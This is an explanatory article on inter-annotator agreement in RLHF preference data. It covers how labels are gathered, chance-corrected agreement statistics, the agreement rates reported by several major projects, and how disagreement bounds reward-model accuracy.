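# Inter-annotator agreement in RLHF preference datasets and what it implies for reward models

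## How preference labels are collected and how agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it where a good answer is easier to recognize than to define. For example, nobody can write a formula for a good summary, but most people can read two summaries and pick one. People often choose differently, and inter-annotator agreement is the general term for how closely their choices match. It matters in RLHF because a second model, the reward model, learns from those choices and then replaces the people for the rest of training.

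Much of what is public about collecting preference labels comes from a few early papers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used such labels to train a model that summarizes Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used them on a much wider range of requests to produce InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used them for open-ended chat (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). These papers still matter largely because developers have disclosed little since. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and that many newer projects use judgments by AI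 models instead.

### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF starts with comparisons, in which a paid labeler sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Output A gives three correct instructions in 40 words. Output B gives the same three, adds a paragraph on why cold water works better than hot, and runs to 150 words. A labeler in a hurry picks A, and one who likes explanations picks B. Neither has made a mistake, but the dataset will record one output as better and the other as worse.

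Next, developers train the reward model. They usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust it until the outputs that labelers chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. In the last step they train the language model itself by reinforcement learning. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score well. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point, partly to keep its outputs close to the kind that the reward model met in training. No labeler takes part in the scoring, so whatever the reward model absorbed from disputed comparisons carries straight through. (Ouyang and colleagues begin with a round of training on answers written by labelers and number their steps accordingly, but the rest is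 the same.)

Labelers compare replies in different ways. Bai and colleagues had them chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from whichever reply the labeler chose. For the harmlessness data, labelers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the *more* harmful reply. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine outputs at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Interfaces often also record how strongly a labeler prefers one reply, but developers commonly discard most of that detail before training and keep only which reply won.

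Turning wins and losses into scores takes an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every output a positive strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at A's share of the two strengths combined. If each strength is written as e^r, where the score r can be any number, a line of algebra gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

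The probability that A is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. If A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.3, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss that is small when the reward model gave high probability to the labeler's actual choice:

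$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

In the example, where A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. If 73% of all labelers would choose A, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A is also 73%, which corresponds to a lead of about 1. The gap in score should therefore be small when labelers are divided and grow as more of them agree.

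In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". For example, it doesn't account for which labeler is choosing. If two thirds of labelers always prefer brevity and one third always prefer reasons, the best-fitting gap between the two answers about wine stains is the same as if every labeler chose the shorter answer two thirds of the time. A single score per output cannot distinguish these cases.

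### Agreement rates and the correction for chance

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people pick the same output. Guessing already earns 50%, since someone who tosses a coin will match any partner half the time, whatever the partner's habits. Two labelers drawn at random from one pool cannot do worse than that on average. If a share p of the pool prefers A, the two coincide with probability

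$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

which never falls below one half. Sampling luck aside, a rate under 50% requires two separate groups with opposed tastes, say researchers who like short answers and labelers who like long ones. The usable scale therefore runs from 50 to 100, and an agreement rate of 60% lies only a fifth of the way from guessing to unanimity.

Chance-corrected statistics build that floor into the number. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula for the most common of them, Cohen's kappa:

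$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Cohen's kappa is (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement rate and P_e is the rate expected if two labelers each kept their usual mix of answers but chose independently of each other. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each of them picked the first output half the time, P_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.726 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.45.

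That conversion assumes that labelers choose each position about equally often. This is usually a fair assumption for comparisons, because "first" and "second" are only positions on a screen, and a developer can shuffle which response appears in each. But if both labelers had chosen the first position 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.68, and the same 72.6% agreement would yield a kappa of only 0.14.

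A widely used scale from 1977 would label 0.45 "moderate", but James notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted. James also notes that scores from different metrics are not always comparable, because each metric makes its own assumptions about chance agreement.

Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly all their answers fall in one category. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives the example of two raters who judge whether a trait is present in 125 people. They agree on 118 of them, or 94.4%, but because both answer "present" nearly every time, the agreement expected by chance is 94.6%. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is therefore slightly negative. Gwet attributes this to the statistics treating every rating as a possible guess, when raters probably guess only when they are unsure.

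Gwet's AC1 replaces the chance term in the kappa equation with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "present" answers. This term peaks at 0.5 when answers split evenly, as they would under pure guessing, and shrinks as the split becomes more uneven. In the example, the term is about 0.05 and AC1 is 0.94. For balanced choices between two outputs, the chance term is the same as kappa's, so 72.6% agreement again gives 0.45.

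AC2 extends the idea to rating scales, where two people can nearly agree. *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (Gwet, 2015) describes how AC2 gives each pair of ratings a weight between 0 and 1, with 1 for an exact match and lower weights for ratings further apart. Under quadratic weighting, a common scheme, two ratings on a seven-point scale get 0.97 if they differ by one point, 0.89 if they differ by two, and 0 if they are at opposite ends. The chance term depends on these weights and on how the ratings are distributed across the seven points.

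An AC2 on a seven-point scale does not determine the agreement rate, which is how often two labelers pick the same output. On a scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", if one labeler always answers "A slightly better" and another always answers "B slightly better", their ratings are always two steps apart. Their quadratic AC2 is about 0.80, but they never pick the same output. If one instead always answers "A much better" and the other "A slightly better", their ratings are still two steps apart and their AC2 is still about 0.80, but they always pick the same output. Anyone with the raw ratings can compute the agreement rate directly.

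Measured agreement depends partly on how much credit the statistic gives for near misses. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared language models' ratings of legal search results with human ratings on a four-point scale. Claude 3 Opus matched the human rating exactly 40% of the time, and a Mistral model 42%. On the AC2 agreement coefficient with quadratic weights, which give partial credit for near misses, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.48 and the Mistral model 0.70. With linear weights, which give less credit for near misses, the Mistral model's score on the same ratings fell to 0.50.

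### What moves an agreement rate

Even plain percentages are hard to compare between projects, because several choices in the design of a study push them up or down.

Agreement rates depend on whose judgments are compared. Agreement among labelers measures consistency within a group, while agreement between labelers and researchers measures how well the group has adopted the researchers' standard. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarization project whose labelers preferred summaries that copied from the source and seldom agreed with the researchers, who thought the resulting model's summaries were fairly poor. Labelers who share a preference like that can agree with each other often and still produce systematic label error, meaning labels that are skewed in the same direction whenever an output has some feature. Agreement rates also depend on whether the judges work alone. OpenAI's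 researchers agreed with each other on about 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed.

Agreement rates also depend on how ties are handled. If labelers agree on 80% of clear cases and 50% of toss-ups, and toss-ups make up 30% of comparisons, the overall rate is 71%. Dropping the toss-ups raises it to 80% without any change in the judgments. Stiennon and colleagues excluded from their agreement figures any comparison on which either person expressed indifference. Bai and colleagues removed comparisons from the dataset itself when the labeler gave the weakest available preference. Some interfaces instead use a scale with an even number of points, which Lambert notes doesn't allow ties. A labeler who sees no difference must then guess, which pulls agreement toward 50%.

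Agreement also depends on how similar the two outputs are. In the summarization project, the hardest comparisons were between two samples from the same trained model, and the easiest were between a sample from a weaker model and a human-written summary. The least proficient labelers agreed with researchers on about 65% of the hardest pairs, while the most proficient agreed with them on about 85% of the easiest. That gap reflects both difficulty and skill, but the researchers' own agreement rates also differed by about 15 points between the same kinds of pair, so difficulty probably accounts for much of it.

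The effect of screening on agreement is harder to interpret because projects screened for different things. Stiennon and colleagues kept only labelers who passed a threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers, gave them regular feedback, and later dismissed the weakest, so a high agreement rate with the researchers is partly a result of that selection. Ouyang and colleagues used a test meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. A separate set of labelers who did not take the test agreed with each other somewhat more often than those who passed it, so screening does not necessarily raise agreement. Bai and colleagues spot-checked labelers' writing instead of their labels, on the guess that good writers would be good judges, and largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

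All of these figures rest on less evidence than the size of the datasets suggests. Labeling a comparison a second time costs as much as labeling a new one, and developers have generally chosen to label new ones. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison and drew about 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool. Disagreement can be measured only on comparisons that more than one person has labeled, so a published agreement rate is an estimate from a small subset that is not always representative. Stiennon and colleagues' main figure for agreement between labelers and researchers covers only pairs of summaries from one early model, because the researchers had labeled those the most.

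Bai and colleagues measured agreement on only about 320 comparisons, so the standard error is almost three percentage points. They also suspected the sample was poor, because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. Papers also report error margins differently. Stiennon and colleagues use one standard error, while Ouyang and colleagues use a 95% confidence interval, which is about twice as wide for the same data.

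## The agreement rates that were reported

### Summarization in 2019 and 2020

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on people's judgments of text. Tasks included continuing fiction in a positive tone and summarizing Reddit posts, where labelers favored summaries copied from the source text. Labelers picked the best of four outputs, so two labelers choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

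The labeling company Scale AI handled quality control. A few trusted labelers learned the task and answered a large set of questions, and Scale kept the questions on which several of them agreed. It mixed these into the work of freelancers and dropped anyone who did badly on them. The researchers sometimes supplied reference answers, but Scale mostly selected freelancers for agreeing with other labelers.

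For 5% of questions, Scale collected answers from five different labelers, and two of the researchers later answered a sample of 100 themselves. On the positive continuations, two researchers picked the same output 62% of the time, two labelers 38%, and a researcher and a labeler 44%. On the Reddit summaries, the rates were 61% for two researchers, 46% for two labelers, and 38% for a researcher and a labeler. (The main text gives 38% and 46% as the researchers' agreement with labelers, apparently by mistake. In the appendix, which has the full breakdown, those are the rates for pairs of labelers.)

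The summary figures are odd. If the labelers had simply been less careful than the researchers, a researcher and a labeler should have agreed at a rate somewhere between the other two. A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose each person either recognizes the best output, with a probability that depends on their group, or guesses. Then

$$A_{RL} - c = \sqrt{(A_{RR} - c)(A_{LL} - c)}$$

where A is an agreement rate, R and L stand for researcher and labeler, and c is the rate expected from guessing. For the positive continuations, the formula predicts that a researcher and a labeler will agree 47% of the time, close to the actual 44%. For the summaries it predicts 52%, and the actual rate was 38%, with a margin of five points. Carelessness doesn't explain a gap that large. The labelers probably had their own shared idea of a good summary.

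The instructions may have encouraged this. Labelers had to penalize inaccuracy but had no instruction against copying, and copying sentences is an easy way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the posts, and labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people.

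Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix this in 2020. They hired labelers from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, paid them by the hour, and trained them directly. During training, labelers compared summaries and in some cases immediately learned which one the researchers had chosen and why. In the real task, they wrote down their interpretation of each summary before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They could also discuss hard cases in a shared chat room or on video calls with the researchers.

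Agreement between labelers and researchers on choices between two summaries rose to 77 ± 2%. Researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time on the same kind of pair. The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that labelers predicted a researcher's choice better than another researcher did. About 120 independent comparisons would give a standard error of four points.

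The 77% is also the most favorable figure, because it covers only pairs of summaries from one early model. Across the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with researchers 73 ± 3% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. With agreement rates of 72% among labelers and 73% among researchers, the formula gives a predicted agreement between the two groups of 72% to 73%, so there is no longer any sign that the labelers had a standard of their own.

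Agreement between researchers hardly changed. Cohen's kappa, which allows a rough comparison between four-way and two-way choices, was about 0.48 for two researchers in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. For a researcher and a labeler, it rose from 0.17 to 0.46 on the full training set. Closer supervision is the more likely cause of that rise, though better models may account for some of it. If the summaries had just become easier to compare, the researchers should have agreed with each other more often too.

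### Open-ended requests and chat

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to judge answers to a much wider range of requests, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. Fiction and other free writing made up almost half of the requests, and summarization only about 4%. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A held-out group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

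Ouyang and colleagues compare these rates with the 73% for researchers on the summarization project. The 72% for that project's labelers is a closer match, and it is nearly identical to the rate for the InstructGPT training labelers. The similarity is a little surprising given how broad the InstructGPT task is. Perhaps open-ended requests produce more obvious failures, such as an answer that ignores the instruction, and agreement on these offsets the disagreement over matters of taste.

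The gap between the two groups is probably not due to chance. The 95% intervals imply standard errors of about 0.8 and 0.7 points, so the 4.7-point difference is more than four times its standard error. This may overstate the precision, since one labeler's ranking of several outputs yields many related comparisons. Screening could have lowered agreement if people who are sensitive to different groups notice different problems. But the test also checked how often candidates ranked outputs the way the researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75%, which should have raised agreement.

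The groups may also have judged different material. The held-out labelers worked only on evaluations, where some models differed greatly in quality. For example, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Most training comparisons were between outputs of similar models. Labelers also followed different instructions, putting helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the training labelers' rate comes mainly from training data, either difference could account for the gap.

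Bai and colleagues reported a much lower figure, about 63%, and called it poor compared with the two OpenAI projects. But their figure measures how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers, so it is comparable only to the summarization project's figures for agreement between labelers and researchers. The InstructGPT rates measure agreement among labelers.

Most of the data came from US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Early on, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of it. Bai and colleagues checked these workers' writing but not their labels, and did not select workers based on agreement.

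The 63% is weak evidence of how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other. If Anthropic's researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time, as OpenAI's did, and the crowdworkers differed from them only by guessing more often, the formula gives 57% for two crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers instead shared tastes that the researchers lacked, the rate could be 75% or higher.

There is some evidence that crowdworkers had tastes in common. Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. A researcher who tried the link would presumably choose the other reply. Crowdworkers also knew what they had wanted, because they were choosing between answers to their own questions, while the researchers had to infer it from the conversation.

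### Llama 2

Meta collected far more data than the other projects, about 1.4 million comparisons for the Llama 2 chat models it released in 2023. Labelers wrote a prompt, saw replies from two versions of the model, and had to choose one. They also marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure".

Meta's description of this process gives no agreement rate. It mentions only that labelers agreed more often when the two replies were more distinct. As the models improved, a growing share of comparisons fell into the weakest category, so agreement probably declined during the project.

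The agreement figures Meta published come from evaluations of the finished models. In the helpfulness evaluation, three people compared a Llama 2 reply with another model's reply on a seven-point scale for each of about 4,000 prompts. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lower when the models were closely matched, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and higher when one was clearly better. These figures can't be compared with the 72.6% for InstructGPT, because they don't cover the training comparisons and don't measure how often two people picked the same reply.

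Agreement scores were much higher in Meta's safety evaluation. Three people rated individual replies from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 counted as violations, and the average AC2 for Llama 2 replies was 0.92. But violations were rare, at roughly 4% of replies for one of the larger models. Two raters who each flagged a random 4% of replies without reading them would agree on 92% of replies, and their AC1 for the choice between "violation" and "no violation" would also be 0.92. Meta's raters surely did better than that, and AC2 on a five-point scale is calculated differently. Still, when violations are this rare, a high value is weak evidence that raters flagged the same replies.

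### Judging helpfulness and safety separately

These projects differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute a gap in agreement to any one difference. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a controlled test. In its standard procedure, crowdworkers ranked replies from a small chat model separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers also had crowdworkers judge replies from the project's first round by overall preference alone.

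Agreement was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, but only 61.7% for overall preference. One of the paper's examples suggests why. A user asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and warns about the law, and the other answers in full. Two labelers could agree that the full answer is more "helpful" and the refusal is safer, but disagree about which is better overall.

This kind of conflict could produce the drop without being very common. If labelers agreed on 68% of pairs where the same reply is better on both counts, and on 50% of pairs that involve a trade-off, the overall rate would be 61.7% with trade-offs in about a third of pairs. That seems plausible, since most of the first-round prompts came from safety datasets.

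Dai and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates. If each rate came from 500 comparisons, the standard error of the difference between two of them would be about three percentage points, so the drop from 69.0% would be fairly convincing and the drop from 66.5% less so.

Their researchers also inspected 10% of the labels, and the share they approved fell from at least 90% to below 80% when labelers gave only an overall preference. These approval rates are not comparable to the agreement rates from other projects. A reviewer who considers a pair a toss-up can approve either label, but an independent labeler has to choose one and will often choose differently.

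### Comparing the figures

The table converts all margins to one standard error, and the approximate values of kappa assume balanced choices.

| Project | What was measured | Agreement | Standard error (points) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two labelers, best of four Reddit summaries | 46% | 2 | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researcher and labeler, same task | 38% | 5 | 0.17 |
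| Ziegler and colleagues | Two researchers, same task | 61% | 5 | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and labeler, pairs from one early model | 77% | 2 | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers, pairs from the same model | 73% | 4 | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and labeler, all training data | 73% | 3 | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers, training data | 72% | not given | 0.44 |
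| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training labelers | 72.6% | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two held-out labelers | 77.3% | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker, chat replies | 63% | 2.7 | 0.26 |
| Meta (Llama 2) | Three raters, seven-point helpfulness scale, final evaluation | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 | not given | – |
| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.0% | not given | 0.38 |
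| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.5% | not given | 0.33 |
| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers, overall preference | 61.7% | not given | 0.23 |

The clearest gap between similar measurements is between Anthropic's 63% and the 73% for labelers and researchers across OpenAI's summarization data, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. Some of Anthropic's design choices should have narrowed the gap. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmfulness in separate tasks, which seems to raise agreement, and the dataset left out the weakest preferences. Plausible causes of the gap include that Anthropic's crowdworkers weren't trained in the researchers' standard, that chatting differs from summarizing, and that the 320 examples may have been unusually hard.

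Trade-offs between helpfulness and safety could also explain why Dai and colleagues found much less agreement on overall preference than Ouyang and colleagues did. The InstructGPT labelers also had to weigh several qualities in a single ranking, but they faced fewer conflicts because only about 7% of their training prompts involved sensitive content, and they had instructions to resolve conflicts by putting helpfulness first.

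Several of the rates are close to 73%, but this is more likely a coincidence than a general fact about human preferences. Agreement varied by about 20 points within the summarization project alone, so a different mix of labelers and comparisons would have produced a different average.

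## How far disagreement limits reward-model accuracy

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons held out of its training data on which it gives the higher score to the output the labeler chose. If two labelers pick the same output only about 73% of the time, it seems that a reward model can't match a labeler more often than that. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) applied the same argument to sentiment classifiers for 13 languages, comparing them with the people who had labeled the tweets. Its main hypothesis was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. In Albanian and Spanish, for example, the classifier did barely better than chance, and agreement between annotators was about as low.

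The highest accuracy a reward model can reach is at least the inter-annotator agreement rate and usually higher, so the agreement rate is not a strict limit.

### Deriving the bounds

Suppose 80% of labelers prefer output A and 20% prefer output B. Two labelers drawn at random both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. A reward model that scores A higher matches a random labeler 80% of the time. A second labeler would match less often because they would sometimes choose B.

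In general, let q be the share of labelers who prefer A, and let m = |2q − 1| be the margin between the two camps, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. Written in terms of m, the earlier formula for the chance that two labelers agree becomes (1 + m²)/2. (*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves the equivalent formula for disagreement.) The best possible predictor always picks the majority's choice, and it matches a single label with probability (1 + m)/2. Averaging over all comparisons gives the agreement rate a and the accuracy ceiling C:

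$$a = \frac{1 + \text{mean}(m^2)}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{1 + \text{mean}(m)}{2}$$

Since m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, so C is at least a. The mean of m also can't exceed the square root of the mean of m², which is √(2a − 1). Therefore

$$a \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

For the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training labelers, the ceiling is somewhere between 72.6% and 83.6%.

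The highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting individual labels depends on how disagreement is spread across comparisons, even when the overall agreement rate is the same. Suppose two labelers agree about 73% of the time. If labelers are unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is 72.6%. A model that predicts the majority choice then does no better than a single labeler, because the evenly split comparisons have no majority. If labelers instead split about 84 to 16 on every comparison, the ceiling is 83.6%. Real datasets presumably fall in between. For example, if labelers split 95 to 5 on half of the comparisons and 65 to 35 on the other half, they agree about 72.5% of the time and the ceiling is 80%.

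| Labelers | Agreement rate (lowest possible ceiling) | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization, training data | 72% | 83.2% |
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| InstructGPT, held-out labelers | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 80.8% |
| Safe RLHF, safety only | 66.5% | 78.7% |
| Safe RLHF, overall preference | 61.7% | 74.2% |

Some projects report the top of the range as the ceiling. *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for AI travel planners, converts agreement between annotators into a "human reliability ceiling" with a formula that, for two options, equals the upper bound above. The formula assumes that annotators are equally likely to err on every item, so the result is too high if some items are much harder than others.

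Collecting a third label does not narrow the range of possible accuracy ceilings. With two options, if two labelers agree at rate a, three labelers all agree at rate (3a − 1)/2, however the disagreement is spread across comparisons. Learning more about the ceiling requires at least four labels of the same comparison.

### Whether a trained model can beat the agreement rate

The bounds describe a perfect predictor, and a trained model may be much less accurate. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test when a model outperforms its annotators. In their simplest setup, two simulated annotators, who label with some randomness, each label half of the 1,000 items used to train a logistic regression. On new items, the annotators agree with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.16, while the model agrees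 with them at about 0.35. For balanced labels, those values correspond to 58% agreement and roughly 67.5% accuracy. The upper bound for 58% agreement is 70%, about 2.5 percentage points above the model's accuracy.

They then made the task more realistic by giving the annotators different thresholds, varying the randomness of their labels, adding noise to the model's choices, and hiding from the model a variable that the annotators used. The model still beat the agreement rate in 46 of 54 combinations. All eight failures involved the hidden variable, and seven of them also involved noise in the model's choices. Differences between annotators widened the model's lead, because the model learned a compromise closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

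The belief that annotator agreement caps model accuracy may have lasted partly because language classifiers used to miss much of what people were responding to, so they usually scored below the agreement rate. Agreement and accuracy also rise and fall together, which makes agreement look like a cap. But Richie and colleagues cite 20 published systems that had already beaten the agreement rate on their tasks.

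Low agreement still limits reward-model accuracy. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that if labels are only about 60% certain, even a perfect judge can expect to score 60%, and a judge will almost never score above 80% on a test of 100 or more such items. This makes good and bad judges hard to tell apart. In the paper's experiments, models beat people on the uncertain items despite being much weaker than people on the clear ones. A reward model that matches the overall human agreement rate could also be much weaker than people on clear items.

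### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that labelers are interchangeable members of one pool who judge independently, and it uses a single label from that pool as the target. It does not apply to Anthropic's 63% agreement figure, which compares researchers with crowdworkers. The reward model was trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices. If the crowdworkers all had the same preferences, a reward model could predict their choices perfectly, even if those preferences conflicted with the researchers' on 37% of comparisons.

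The independence assumption fails when annotators discuss their choices. OpenAI's researchers agreed 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but that doesn't mean a model could predict 95% of the choices they would have made alone.

The ceiling also applies only to a model that isn't told whose choice it is predicting. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* separates lasting differences between labelers from inconsistency within one labeler. It compares the rate at which two labelers disagree to the rate at which one labeler gives a different answer when asked again. In the earlier example, where two thirds of labelers always prefer brevity and the rest always prefer reasons, two randomly chosen labelers disagree 44% of the time, but each would repeat their own answer. A reward model that gives each output a single score can be right at most 67% of the time, while a model given each labeler's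 preference could be right every time.

Similarly, when a single person or team labels all the data, a model can learn that labeler's judgment. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found that, on a dataset labeled by one team, classifiers of brain recordings could exceed the usual agreement between experts, presumably for this reason. Reward models do not seem close to learning individual users' judgment this well. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on adjusting for differences between raters, cites a benchmark of individual users' preferences on which the best reward models reach 75.9% accuracy.

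### How reward models compare with labelers

In the best early test, from the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries written by the same model and measured how often a single labeler's choice matched that of another labeler, the larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters), and an ensemble of at least three other labelers. The margins are one standard error.

| Summaries compared | Another labeler | Reward model | Ensemble of labelers |
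|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, smaller supervised model | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 70.8 ± 1.8% | 74.4 ± 2.0% |
| Reddit, larger supervised model | 70.8 ± 2.6% | 69.7 ± 1.1% | 73.1 ± 2.9% |
| Reddit, larger model trained with RLHF | 60.4 ± 5.9% | 62.3 ± 2.1% | 66.0 ± 7.6% |
| News articles, larger supervised model | 66.9 ± 4.3% | 66.5 ± 1.3% | 74.5 ± 6.8% |

On the first sample, the reward model predicted a labeler's choice slightly better than another labeler did. However, its lead of 2.2 points is smaller than the standard error of about 2.5, and it was slightly behind on two of the other samples, so it seems to have been about as good as one labeler. Matching a second labeler there is fairly impressive because the reward model had not been trained on news summaries.

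The ensemble scored highest on every sample, but its lead over the reward model was always less than two standard errors. An ensemble is a predictor, so its score can't exceed the ceiling except through sampling error. The ceiling on the first sample is therefore probably at least 74%, several points above the agreement rate.

A related result allows a better guess at the ceiling. In the training data with enough repeated labels, using the majority vote of three labelers instead of a single label raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If every comparison had been either unanimous or a toss-up, the majority vote would have agreed with researchers no more often than a single labeler did. If all comparisons had been equally disputed and researchers chose the way labelers do, agreement would have risen to 78%. The rise to 77% therefore suggests that most comparisons had a modest majority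 on one side.

The same assumption about researchers gives a number. A fresh label matches the majority of three with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3\,\text{mean}(m^2) - \text{mean}(m^4)}{4}$$

An agreement rate of 72% makes the mean of m² equal to 0.44, and a match of 77% then makes the mean of m⁴ equal to 0.24. By Hölder's inequality, the mean of m must be at least 0.44^1.5/√0.24, or about 0.60. That puts the ceiling on reward-model accuracy between 80% and 83%. The estimate is sensitive to the 77% figure, for which Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error. If the true figure were 75%, the lower end of the range would drop from 80% to 76%.

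Their reward models also kept improving with scale, so disagreement had not yet stopped accuracy from rising. Doubling the training data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT's reward models had learned preferences specific to the labelers whose data trained them. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until each group had been held out. Accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4% on labelers who had contributed training data and 69.6 ± 0.9% on held-out labelers. Because each group was held out in turn, one careless group can't explain the drop. The reward models had apparently learned some preferences that not all labelers shared.

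The reward models' 72.4% accuracy is almost the same as the labelers' 72.6% agreement with each other. The models may already be near the highest accuracy they can reach, but that ceiling could be as high as 83.6%, about 11 points above their current accuracy. The published figures aren't enough to determine which is right.

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than crowdworkers did. This is plausible because a model trained on many people's choices can average out their individual errors. With only about 320 comparisons, though, a slight difference could easily be due to chance.

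Accuracy also depends heavily on how close the two replies are in quality. On Meta's own test set, the Llama 2 helpfulness reward model matched the labeler on 80.7% of pairs the labeler had rated "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better". The same reward model would average 67.7% on a test set split equally between these two categories, and 59.9% on one with four "negligibly better" pairs for every "significantly better" pair. As Meta's chat models improved, a growing share of its comparisons fell into the "negligibly better" category, so a falling average would not have meant that the reward model was getting worse.

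The 54.7% accuracy on close pairs may not be the limit. Meta didn't publish how often labelers agreed on these pairs, but even 55% agreement would allow accuracy of up to 66%. Some of the labels may reflect weak preferences that a better model could predict.

### Estimating the ceiling item by item

If many people judge each comparison, a researcher can estimate every split directly and average the majority shares to estimate the accuracy ceiling. Work from 2026 shows that this method can badly overestimate the ceiling when each comparison has few labels. If three labelers judge a pair that is really a toss-up, they will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average majority share is 75%, even though the true ceiling for that pair is 50%.

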